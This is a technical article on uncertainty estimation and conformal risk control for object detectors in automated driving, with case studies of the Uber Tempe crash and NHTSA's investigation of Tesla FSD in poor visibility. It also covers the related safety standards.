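Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues adapt these ideas to detection. They start from a total cost, which is the number of misses times the cost of a miss plus the number of false boxes times the cost of a false box. The researchers let the engineer set a budget for one of the two errors instead, because these costs are hard to define. For example, the engineer can accept losing 5% of the correct boxes and remove as many false ones as possible, or remove 95% of the false boxes and accept the resulting loss of correct ones.

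The program uses labelled validation images to set a threshold on uncertainty. For each possible threshold, it calculates the shares of false and correct boxes it would remove, then picks the threshold that makes best use of the budget. It measures uncertainty as a weighted sum of the entropy of the class scores and the predicted variance of the box edges, divided by the size of the box. A search lasting one to three minutes finds the weights.

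The method was tested with EfficientDet, a compact one-stage detector, on three driving datasets: KITTI, BDD100K and CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. With a 5% loss of correct boxes allowed, it removed about 72% of the false boxes on KITTI, 38% on BDD100K and 45% on CODA. Limiting the loss to 2% roughly halved the number of false boxes removed. Disagreement between repeated passes contributed almost nothing to the best combination, and computing it made the detector about five times slower.

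The percentages hide how many boxes are involved. On KITTI, there were only about 2 false boxes for every 100 correct ones. Losing 5 correct boxes to remove fewer than 2 false ones is a bad trade unless false alarms are worse than misses. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues derive a similar condition for F1, which does not fall as long as:

share of correct boxes lost × (correct + false + missed) ≤ share of false boxes removed × false

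On KITTI, the method met this condition only when a box needed an IoU of 0.8 to count as correct, a strict standard under which many loosely placed boxes count as false.

BDD100K had about 31 false boxes per 100 correct ones, so the method removed about 12 false boxes for every 5 correct ones it lost. If a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms, losing those 5 correct boxes is equivalent to 45 false alarms. Keeping all 17 boxes would have resulted in only 12 false alarms, and flagging them would have been equivalent to 3.4 if each flag counts as 0.2 of a false alarm. Under these weights, the system should use the uncertainty estimate to flag boxes rather than delete them.

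### Conformal risk control

A budget fitted to validation images gives no guarantee about new ones. Conformal risk control, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) in *Conformal Risk Control*, provides one without any assumptions about how the detector works. To limit missed objects to 20%, an engineer would use it as follows:

1. Define the loss for an image as the share of its real objects that have no matching box above the threshold. The loss is 0 if the detector finds everything and 1 if it finds nothing.
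2. Collect n labelled images that the detector did not train on. This is the calibration set.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate the average loss R over the calibration set.
4. Correct the average by adding an imaginary image in which the detector misses everything: (n × R + 1) / (n + 1).
5. Use the highest threshold for which the corrected average is at most 0.2.

The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next image is at most 20%. With 99 calibration images, the condition is (99R + 1)/100 ≤ 0.2, so the observed miss rate may be at most 19.2%. Smaller calibration sets need a wider safety margin:

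| Calibration images | Highest observed miss rate allowed for a 20% budget |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0% |
| 19 | 15.8% |
| 99 | 19.2% |
| 999 | 19.9% |

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the 99 labelled calibration images and the new image could equally well have come in any order. The new image is therefore equally likely to be any of the 100. The chosen threshold keeps the average loss over all 100 at or below 20%, even if the detector misses everything in the new image. The full proof compares this threshold with the one that all 100 images would have given. With that threshold, which can only be the same or higher, the detector misses at least as many objects, and the expected loss on the new image is still at most 20%. The expected loss with the chosen threshold is therefore at most 20% too.

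The method isn't overly cautious either. Under some extra conditions, the expected loss with 99 images is at least 18%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on COCO photographs with a model that lists the classes present in an image without drawing boxes. With a budget of 10% for missed classes, the average miss rate over 1,000 random splits of the images was 9.96%.

The proof also requires that the loss never rise as the threshold falls. The share of missed objects meets this condition because a lower threshold only adds boxes. Precision can rise or fall, since each added box may be right or wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can fail by almost any amount when the loss can go both up and down. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to such losses. The detector studies below use the original version, so they control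 misses but not the number of false alarms.

### An average over images

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and new images. A detector can therefore meet a 20% budget by missing one pedestrian in five in every image, or by missing everyone in one image out of five and no one in the rest. No method can give a useful guarantee for each individual image without further assumptions.

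An engineer can get closer to a guarantee for each image by changing the loss. They can define the loss as 1 if the detector misses more than 20% of the objects in an image and 0 otherwise, then cap the expected loss at 5%. This guarantees that the next image has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 20% limit. It rules out a detector that misses every object in one image out of five, but the images that exceed the limit may still all come from the same foggy morning.

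Fog breaks exchangeability because a car that enters a fog bank sees thousands of foggy images in a row, unlike a random draw from a calibration set of mostly clear ones. In the bound given by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the guaranteed limit rises by the sum, over all calibration images, of how much each image's distribution differs from that of the new image, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 99 calibration images and a difference of only 0.01 for each, the limit rises from 0.20 to 1.19, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

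They also describe a weighted version for cases where the mix of images has changed but the relation between images and objects has not. If foggy images made up 10% of the calibration set but are 50% of those in use, each foggy calibration image gets a weight of 5 and each clear one about 0.56. This restores the guarantee if the engineer knows the weights and the calibration set includes fog of that kind.

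Another approach adds a safety margin for change. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests this on corrupted photographs, using classifiers that output a set of possible labels. The standard method, calibrated on clean images, failed at every severity to meet a strict form of the guarantee. A version with a safety margin met it at low severities, but its performance declined as the corruption became more severe. A larger margin would have helped only by making the label sets larger.

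*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) argues that a system needs a reliable way to abstain when its predictions become too wide to inform a decision, because a guarantee is then of little value. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which cases to answer and a second to control how many labels each answer includes.

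### Guarantees for boxes and labels

Even when a detector finds a pedestrian, it may place the box badly or assign the wrong label. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) adds margins to a detector's boxes so that they contain the real object at a chosen rate. The detector still reports the object but abstains on its exact position. Margins that grew with the predicted uncertainty of each box edge gave tighter boxes than a fixed margin. For a guarantee of at least 60%, the enlarged boxes contained the whole object in 69% to 75% of cases.

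The enlarged boxes met the guarantee on CODA too, even though the detector had trained on BDD100K. But Ries and colleagues had calibrated the margins on other images from CODA, so this does not show that margins fitted in clear weather would hold in fog. The guarantee covers only objects the detector found. Ries and colleagues conclude that the method cannot fully make up for a detector that has become worse.

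SeqCRC, the method in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025), also sets the confidence threshold. It does this first because the threshold determines which boxes the later steps have to correct. It then separately sets a margin for the boxes and a cut-off for the labels. To keep the guarantee valid, it calibrates these later steps with a slightly stricter threshold than the one used in deployment.

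SeqCRC was calibrated on 2,500 COCO photographs and tested on another 2,500. The limit for position and label errors combined was 10%, with a separate limit of 2% for the confidence threshold. The detector DETR stayed within these limits or very close to them in nearly all tests. Each image contained about 7 objects, but DETR had to keep 26.4 boxes per image under the stricter of two losses for the threshold and 18.9 under the looser one.

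Good boxes and short lists of labels were hard to get together. The outcome depended on how the program paired each real object with a predicted box:

| How objects are paired with boxes | Average stretch of the boxes | Average number of labels per box |
|---|---|---|
| By position | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| By label | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| By a mixture of both | 1.40 | 8.7 |

A stretch of 1.40 means the box is 1.4 times its original size in each direction, so it covers about twice the area. Each row shows the best result for that kind of pairing. Many other combinations of settings met the guarantee but produced boxes as large as the image or produced dozens of labels, which a planner could not use.

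The guarantee for the threshold is also weaker than it sounds, because both losses compare only the number of boxes with the number of objects. If an image has five pedestrians and the detector draws five boxes on bushes, the loss is zero. The error shows up only in the later steps, where the margins must grow until the boxes reach the pedestrians. Andéol and colleagues acknowledge that SeqCRC guarantees recall but does not limit false alarms.

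Taylor and colleagues re-ran four of the YOLOv8 tests with the published code. The number of boxes and the overall error rates closely matched the published results, but the boxes needed far less stretching (in one case 1.24 instead of 4.54). They attribute the difference to a probable error in how the code rescales boxes when it processes several images at once. When they processed eight images at a time on a smaller test set, the stretch rose to 4.70. The published results therefore probably make YOLOv8's boxes look much worse than they are.

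### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

If fog makes images non-exchangeable with clear ones, an engineer can calibrate on foggy images alone. Taylor and colleagues tried this with YOLOv8x, which they had not retrained for bad weather. They used 889 photographs of fog, rain, sand and snow from DAWN, and scenes from different times of day and kinds of weather from BDD100K. Their loss required a matching box on each object, with a 20% limit on misses, and they split the images randomly into calibration and test halves 200 times.

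| Images | Threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | one for all conditions | 25.1% | not given |
| DAWN, each condition | one per condition | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | set on clear days | 28% to 36% | not given |
| BDD100K, night | one per condition | within the 20% budget | 43 to 117 |

With one threshold for all conditions, the miss rate in fog exceeded the budget in 98% of the splits. The average over all conditions can still meet the budget, because foggy photographs are only 29% of the collection and the detector may miss fewer objects in the rest, but that doesn't help a driver in fog. Separate thresholds kept the miss rate within the budget in every condition, with a modest drawback in DAWN and a very large one at night.

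The cost rule can help decide whether the extra detections at night are worth the extra false alarms. Suppose a night image contains 15 objects and the lower threshold cuts the share missed from 36% to 20%, so the detector finds 2.4 more objects. If it also raises 100 more false alarms, that is about 42 for each extra object, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 42 times as bad as a false alarm. If the system flagged the extra boxes for checking instead, and each flag counted as 0.2 of a false alarm, the ratio would fall to the equivalent of about 8 false alarms per extra object, but only if someone or something could still check every flagged box.

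The separate thresholds also require the system to identify the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to do this from the camera image alone, but their estimators could not reliably identify fog. If the system misclassifies fog as rain, it applies the wrong threshold and the guarantee no longer holds. Even within fog, the guarantee is an average over the foggy photographs in the calibration set, so the detector may miss far more than 20% in the densest fog.

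They therefore propose the cost rule instead, which doesn't require the system to identify the weather. In their completed tests, separate weather thresholds gave no real advantage in minimising total cost, which was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. Their attempts to choose a threshold for each image also failed the tests they had specified in advance. Adding the detector's internal outputs to the model that estimates probabilities lowered the cost by a further 2.8% on BDD100K and a negligible 0.5% on DAWN.

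The results for the miss budget and the cost rule are consistent. A miss budget requires the same recall at night as by day, however many false alarms result. The cost rule stops lowering the threshold once detecting one more object adds more than L false alarms. It therefore allows more misses at night, when slowing down may be more important than looking at more boxes.

Much of the work on this second approach is still planned. Taylor and colleagues intend to compare its total cost with that of the simpler thresholds on BDD100K and DAWN, and to test whether recalibrating for each condition corrects the low probabilities in fog. They also plan to restore the miss guarantee by applying conformal risk control to L itself. The system would then use the higher of the engineer's value and the value needed to meet the miss budget.

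No choice of L or threshold can recover an object that has no box. In Taylor and colleagues' tests, 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box even at a threshold of 0.001, so no setting could meet a miss budget of 10%. They cite a study of railway signals in which two of three ready-made detectors could not meet the required budget for the same reason, even though that study's method could enlarge their boxes.

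For these objects, the system has to abstain on a region or the whole image, and the same decision rule extends to that case. If an image is likely to contain N pedestrians and the detector finds a share r of them, the expected loss from misses is L × N × (1 − r). The system should abstain if slowing down or handing over control is less harmful than that. With 5 pedestrians, L = 9, and a handover as bad as 20 false alarms, it should abstain whenever r is below 0.56. If recall is 0.90 in clear weather, the expected misses are as bad as 4.5 false alarms, so the system should carry on. If recall falls to 0.18 in fog, they are as bad as 37, and it should hand over control even if it has detected nothing. The system would have to estimate the number of pedestrians from earlier frames or a map, and the recall from a monitor of image condition.

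## How trackers, planners and people use the warning

An estimate that fog has cut recall to 0.4 makes nobody safer until something acts on it. In a car, that can be the tracker, which links boxes from one frame to the next, the planner, which sets the speed and path, or the driver. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, point out that safety engineers assess a whole car, so no technique can make a neural network safe on its own. When engineers can't make a component reliable enough by design, they add a safety mechanism in three steps:

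1. List the faults that matter, such as "misses a pedestrian" or "mistakes a pedestrian for a car".
2. Find a way to detect each fault while the car is driving.
3. Design a reaction that prevents harm or passes the problem to a part of the system that can handle it.

Uncertainty estimates belong to the second step. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that a fault is either present or absent, so a continuous uncertainty value is useful only for deciding which. That is true for an alarm, but a tracker or planner can often make better use of the value itself than of a yes-or-no decision.

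Engineers also need to know what share of faults the mechanism detects. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic failures in cars, calls this diagnostic coverage. For hardware, it counts 60% as low, 90% as medium and 99% as high. The traffic-sign monitor described earlier would fall between low and medium when set to flag 80% of missed signs.

### Tracking through missed detections

A tracker keeps a list of objects with their positions and speeds. For each new frame, it predicts where each object should be, looks for a box close to that position and updates the track. This makes a low-scoring box more useful to a tracker than to a detector working on single images.

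Suppose that in fog, a detector puts a box with a score of about 0.2 on 30% of the pedestrians it can't find with a higher score. On any given patch of empty road, it produces such a box in 2% of frames. The box is 15 times as likely if a pedestrian is there, so it multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 15. This raises the probability of a pedestrian from 0.1% to only 1.5% on one patch of road, but from 84% to 99% on another where the tracker already expected a pedestrian.

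ByteTrack, a tracker published in 2021, first matches high-scoring boxes to tracks, then tries to match low-scoring boxes to the remaining tracks. It discards any low-scoring box that matches no track, so it helps with a pedestrian whom the detector found before the fog thickened, but not with one who was in thick fog from the start. It also needs the detector to pass on its low-scoring boxes, which a system with a single threshold of 0.5 would delete.

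When the detector returns no box, the tracker can update the probability that an object is present using the earlier calculation for a crossing where the detector finds no pedestrian. The starting probability is the tracker's estimate from the previous frame instead of 20%, so each further miss lowers it again. The table starts with an estimate of 0.9 and ignores false alarms.

| Recall | Before | After one miss | After two | After three |
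|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, clear air | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.4, fog | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

In clear air, two misses are good evidence that an object has gone, but in fog it takes nine to bring the probability that it is still there below 0.1. At ten frames per second, a tracker that still used a recall of 0.9 in fog would drop a pedestrian after 0.2 seconds instead of 0.9 seconds. If it used a recall of 0.4 on a clear day, it would keep tracking people who had left the road, and the car would slow down unnecessarily. The tracker therefore needs a current estimate of recall, which an image-level monitor might supply.

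The calculation treats each miss as independent of the last, but consecutive frames look much alike, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one foggy frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. If 90% of misses on a pedestrian are followed by another, the second miss lowers the probability that the pedestrian is there only from 0.84 to 0.83. An engineer should therefore measure how often misses repeat in video, because recall on separate photographs doesn't measure this.

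A track maintained without new detections can become inaccurate. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second could be 1.4 metres from the last known position after one second without a box, so the planner has to allow for a wider area the longer the boxes are missing.

### Lost history in the Tempe crash

A tracker can also discard what it has learned about an object that its sensors detect continuously. This happened on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, which shows what can happen when a system handles uncertain labels badly, even without a degraded image. The road was dry and lit, and the car recorded no sensor failures.

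Uber's system combined lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras. It predicted an object's path from its label and its previous positions. It expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the system ignored all the earlier positions. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data:

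| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

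The woman was walking across the road the whole time. A person walks seven or eight metres in 5.6 seconds, so her successive positions would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane, however the system labelled her. The system also had no way to predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and it never labelled her as a pedestrian.

The recorded speeds show that losing the history left the car too little distance to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from her and travelling at 20 metres per second. It could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within the system's own limits on braking force and on how quickly that force could build up. When the system first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

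The system then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the system was meant to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator until the delay had ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. The system was also designed not to brake hard if braking could only reduce the force of a collision. The delay probably mattered less than the lost history. The system limited how fast braking could build up, so braking at once would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35.

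Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that its braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber later changed its own system to keep an object's history when the label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake hard even when it can't avoid a collision. Uber also left Volvo's system on.

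A label that keeps switching is itself a warning, much like disagreement between repeated predictions. A tracker could respond by keeping several possible labels for the object and predicting a path for each. The planner would then have received a crossing pedestrian as one possibility several seconds earlier.

### What a planner needs from a probability

A planner can apply the earlier cost rule to its own actions and choose the one with the lowest expected cost, without first deciding whether an object is real. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach for software that acts on a model's confidence.

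Suppose a collision counts as a loss of 100. Easing off the accelerator counts as a loss of 0.2, for the delay, and prevents 70% of collisions. Braking hard counts as a loss of 2, because a car behind might run into this one, and prevents 95%.

| Probability of a pedestrian ahead | Carry on | Ease off | Brake hard | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.01 | carry on |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.05 | ease off |
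| 0.05 | 5.00 | 1.70 | 2.25 | ease off |
| 0.20 | 20.00 | 6.20 | 3.00 | brake hard |

The best action changes at probabilities of 0.3% and 7.2%. Canal and colleagues point out that a probability needs to be accurate only near such cut-offs. If the planner receives 70% when the true probability is 50%, it brakes hard either way. If it receives 10% instead of 5%, it brakes hard when it should have eased off.

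With these costs, both cut-offs are far below 0.3, so they too fall in the range that many calibration studies leave out.

### Speed and reliable range

A planner can also respond to a warning before any pedestrian appears. A car should be able to stop within its reliable range, the distance up to which its detector finds objects often enough to depend on. If the car reacts after t seconds and brakes at a metres per second squared, it needs this distance to stop from speed v:

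d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Solving for the highest speed that fits within a range d gives:

v = −a × t + √(a² × t² + 2 × a × d)

| Reliable range | Highest speed, dry road (a = 6) | Highest speed, wet road (a = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 28 m/s (101 km/h) | 23 m/s |
| 50 m | 22 m/s (78 km/h) | 18 m/s |
| 30 m | 16 m/s (58 km/h) | 14 m/s |
| 20 m | 13 m/s (46 km/h) | 11 m/s |

The table assumes a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. When fog cuts the range from 80 metres to 30, the maximum safe speed on a dry road falls by less than half, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A planner can therefore shorten the stopping distance considerably with even a moderate slowdown.

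Fog may also lengthen the reaction time. If a detector has a recall of 0.4 and its misses are independent, it needs five frames to have a 92% chance of finding a pedestrian at least once. At ten frames per second, this could add half a second to the reaction time, which would lower the highest safe speed for a 30-metre range from 16 to 14 metres per second. The safe speed drops further if misses tend to persist from one frame to the next.

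Slowing down also takes time. A car that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 6 seconds and 130 metres to slow from 28 to 16 metres per second. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 2 seconds and 44 metres, but it could surprise the driver behind. In the earlier fog-bank example, the warning came 1.7 seconds before the system lost the object, or 3.4 seconds before with temperature scaling. Neither leaves enough time to brake gently, so a planner would have to start slowing the car when the image first deteriorates, before the scores of individual objects begin to fall.

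If the range becomes too short for any useful speed, the car has to stop. Stopping in a traffic lane in fog is also dangerous, because the drivers behind can't see far either. A planner that waits until its cameras have failed may no longer be able to find the hard shoulder, so it needs part of the warning margin to pull off the road.

### Shifting weight to other sensors

A car with radar or lidar can rely more on those sensors when its cameras deteriorate. It doesn't need a special rule for this if it knows how well each sensor is working. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a stopped vehicle ahead. The radar detects 80% of such vehicles and reports one on 10% of empty roads, so a radar report multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the probability to 30%. The camera's detector produces no box.

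The missing box lowers the probability to 4% if the camera's recall is 0.9, but only to 20% if the recall is 0.4. Under the costs in the previous example, the planner would ease off in the first case and brake hard in the second. If the system used the clear-weather recall in fog, the camera's missing box would wrongly cancel most of the radar's evidence.

The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Fog can break this assumption for cameras and lidar because it scatters the light both use, while radar waves pass through it with little loss. Radar therefore complements a camera better in fog, though it gives less detail about an object's shape. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that a lidar detector's scores became much less well calibrated under corruption, so lidar may be unreliable at the same time as the camera.

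When sensors contradict each other, a system needs a rule to decide between them, which safety engineers call a voter. Aravantinos and Schlicht suggest that uncertainty estimates could help resolve these conflicts even where engineers don't use the estimates to detect faults, but they leave this to future work.

### Handing control to a driver

A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, found that drivers took over from an automated system in 2.7 seconds on average. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They responded faster in urgent situations, and faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone.

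In the fog-bank example, a warning margin of 1.7 seconds would be too short for the average driver, and one of 3.4 seconds would leave 0.7 seconds to spare. If the scores fell four times as fast, the uncorrected margin would be 0.4 seconds. The average is also a poor design target, because many drivers need longer. A driver who touches the brake or the wheel may not yet have understood the situation.

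If stopping depends on a driver who takes 3 seconds to start braking, the speed formula allows only 8 metres per second at a range of 30 metres, half the speed that automatic braking allows. A driver may see further than the detector, but in thick fog the driver may see no further, and handing over control is then a poor substitute for slowing down first.

A driver also has to believe the alarm. Suppose that poor visibility impairs the detector during 1% of driving time, and that a monitor raises an alarm during 90% of that time and 5% of the rest. Only about 15% of the alarm time is then justified, even though the monitor seems accurate. For half of it to be justified, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

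In a 2007 review of experiments on automated aids, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon found that people did worse with an aid that was right less than about 70% of the time than with no aid at all. One way to reduce false alarms is to warn only when the monitor flags ten frames in a row. This removes brief false alarms but delays every real warning by a second at ten frames per second, and it doesn't help if harmless haze triggers the monitor for minutes at a time.

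Too few alarms can also do harm, because people stop watching a system that seems to work. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

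Uber had also contributed by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one and by rarely checking recordings of operators' behavior, although it had the means. The system had switched between labels for several seconds without giving the operator any sign of difficulty. A designer who relies on a person as the fallback therefore has to tell that person when the system is having difficulty and check that they are watching.

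### The investigation of Tesla in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses only cameras to drive under a driver's supervision. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and developed software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes.

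NHTSA closed that first phase on 18 March 2026 and moved to an engineering analysis. By then it had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust or fog, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

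These findings describe a silent failure, or a warning margin close to zero, in cars on public roads. They don't show how often this happens, because the investigators looked at crashes and not at drives on which the system warned in time. NHTSA also believes that some crashes may be missing, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented crashes from being identified consistently.

Tesla started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about both the original and the updated version. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and will examine six more recent incidents. The agency must do such an analysis before it can require a recall, according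 to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), which cites Reuters.

In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a list of 24 requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several would provide the figures needed to calculate a warning margin. For each kind of poor visibility, Tesla has to state the time between these events:

- an obstruction comes into view and the system recognises it
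- the system recognises the problem and alerts the driver
- the system alerts the driver and disengages

NHTSA also wants to know how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. Combined with the car's speed, these distances would show whether the car could stop within FSD's reliable range.

Other requests concern the balance between missed warnings and false ones. Tesla has to describe any changes it made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility and give the numbers of correct and false detections before a release. It also has to explain a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In the takeover studies, drivers responded more slowly to visual signals alone, though a quieter alert may annoy them less.

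Drivers' beliefs about the system also affect how early they need a warning. NHTSA says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities or that they had to intervene. It asks Tesla whether public statements such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" are accurate. A driver who believes that claim has less reason to watch the road in snow and would need an even earlier warning.

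Tesla asked for more time on eight of the requests, including those on driver alerts and false detections. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved their deadline from 12 August to 23 September. By early December 2026, the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

### Standards and rules

UN Regulation No. 157 already requires something close to a warning margin. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant supervision. The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the system can detect other vehicles, and this range must be at least 46 metres for a system limited to 60 km/h. The system must also detect conditions that shorten this range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver.

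If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it begins slowing to a stop. That gives most drivers plenty of time, but the system has to keep driving while it waits. At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in 10 seconds, more than three times the minimum detection range. A request made when the cameras are about to fail would come too late, so the system must either get an earlier warning or still be able to slow the car by itself.

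Of the two main ISO standards for road vehicle safety, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise from the limits of a system's intended performance, for example when a working camera can't see through fog. Manufacturers have to identify the conditions that trigger these hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that ISO 26262 lists typical faults for hardware but not for neural networks, so each developer has to draw up its own list.

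American rules required much less when the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash. Federal guidance encouraged but did not require developers to publish a safety self-assessment, and it included no method for evaluating a system. In Arizona, a company testing cars with nobody inside had to state in writing that the cars could reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a complete stop, if the system failed. The state had no process for checking this statement, and companies testing with an operator in the car did not have to provide one. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require self-assessments and evaluate them.

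Neither the ISO standards nor Regulation No. 157 require a detector's confidence scores to be calibrated. They require evidence of how the whole system behaves. An engineer could meet that requirement with calibrated scores, a separate visibility sensor or a low speed limit. In its more detailed letter, NHTSA asks for the confidence value that triggers each alert and the numbers of correct and false triggers. The agency could use those numbers to work out how often an alert is right, but it doesn't ask whether the confidence value matches that frequency.
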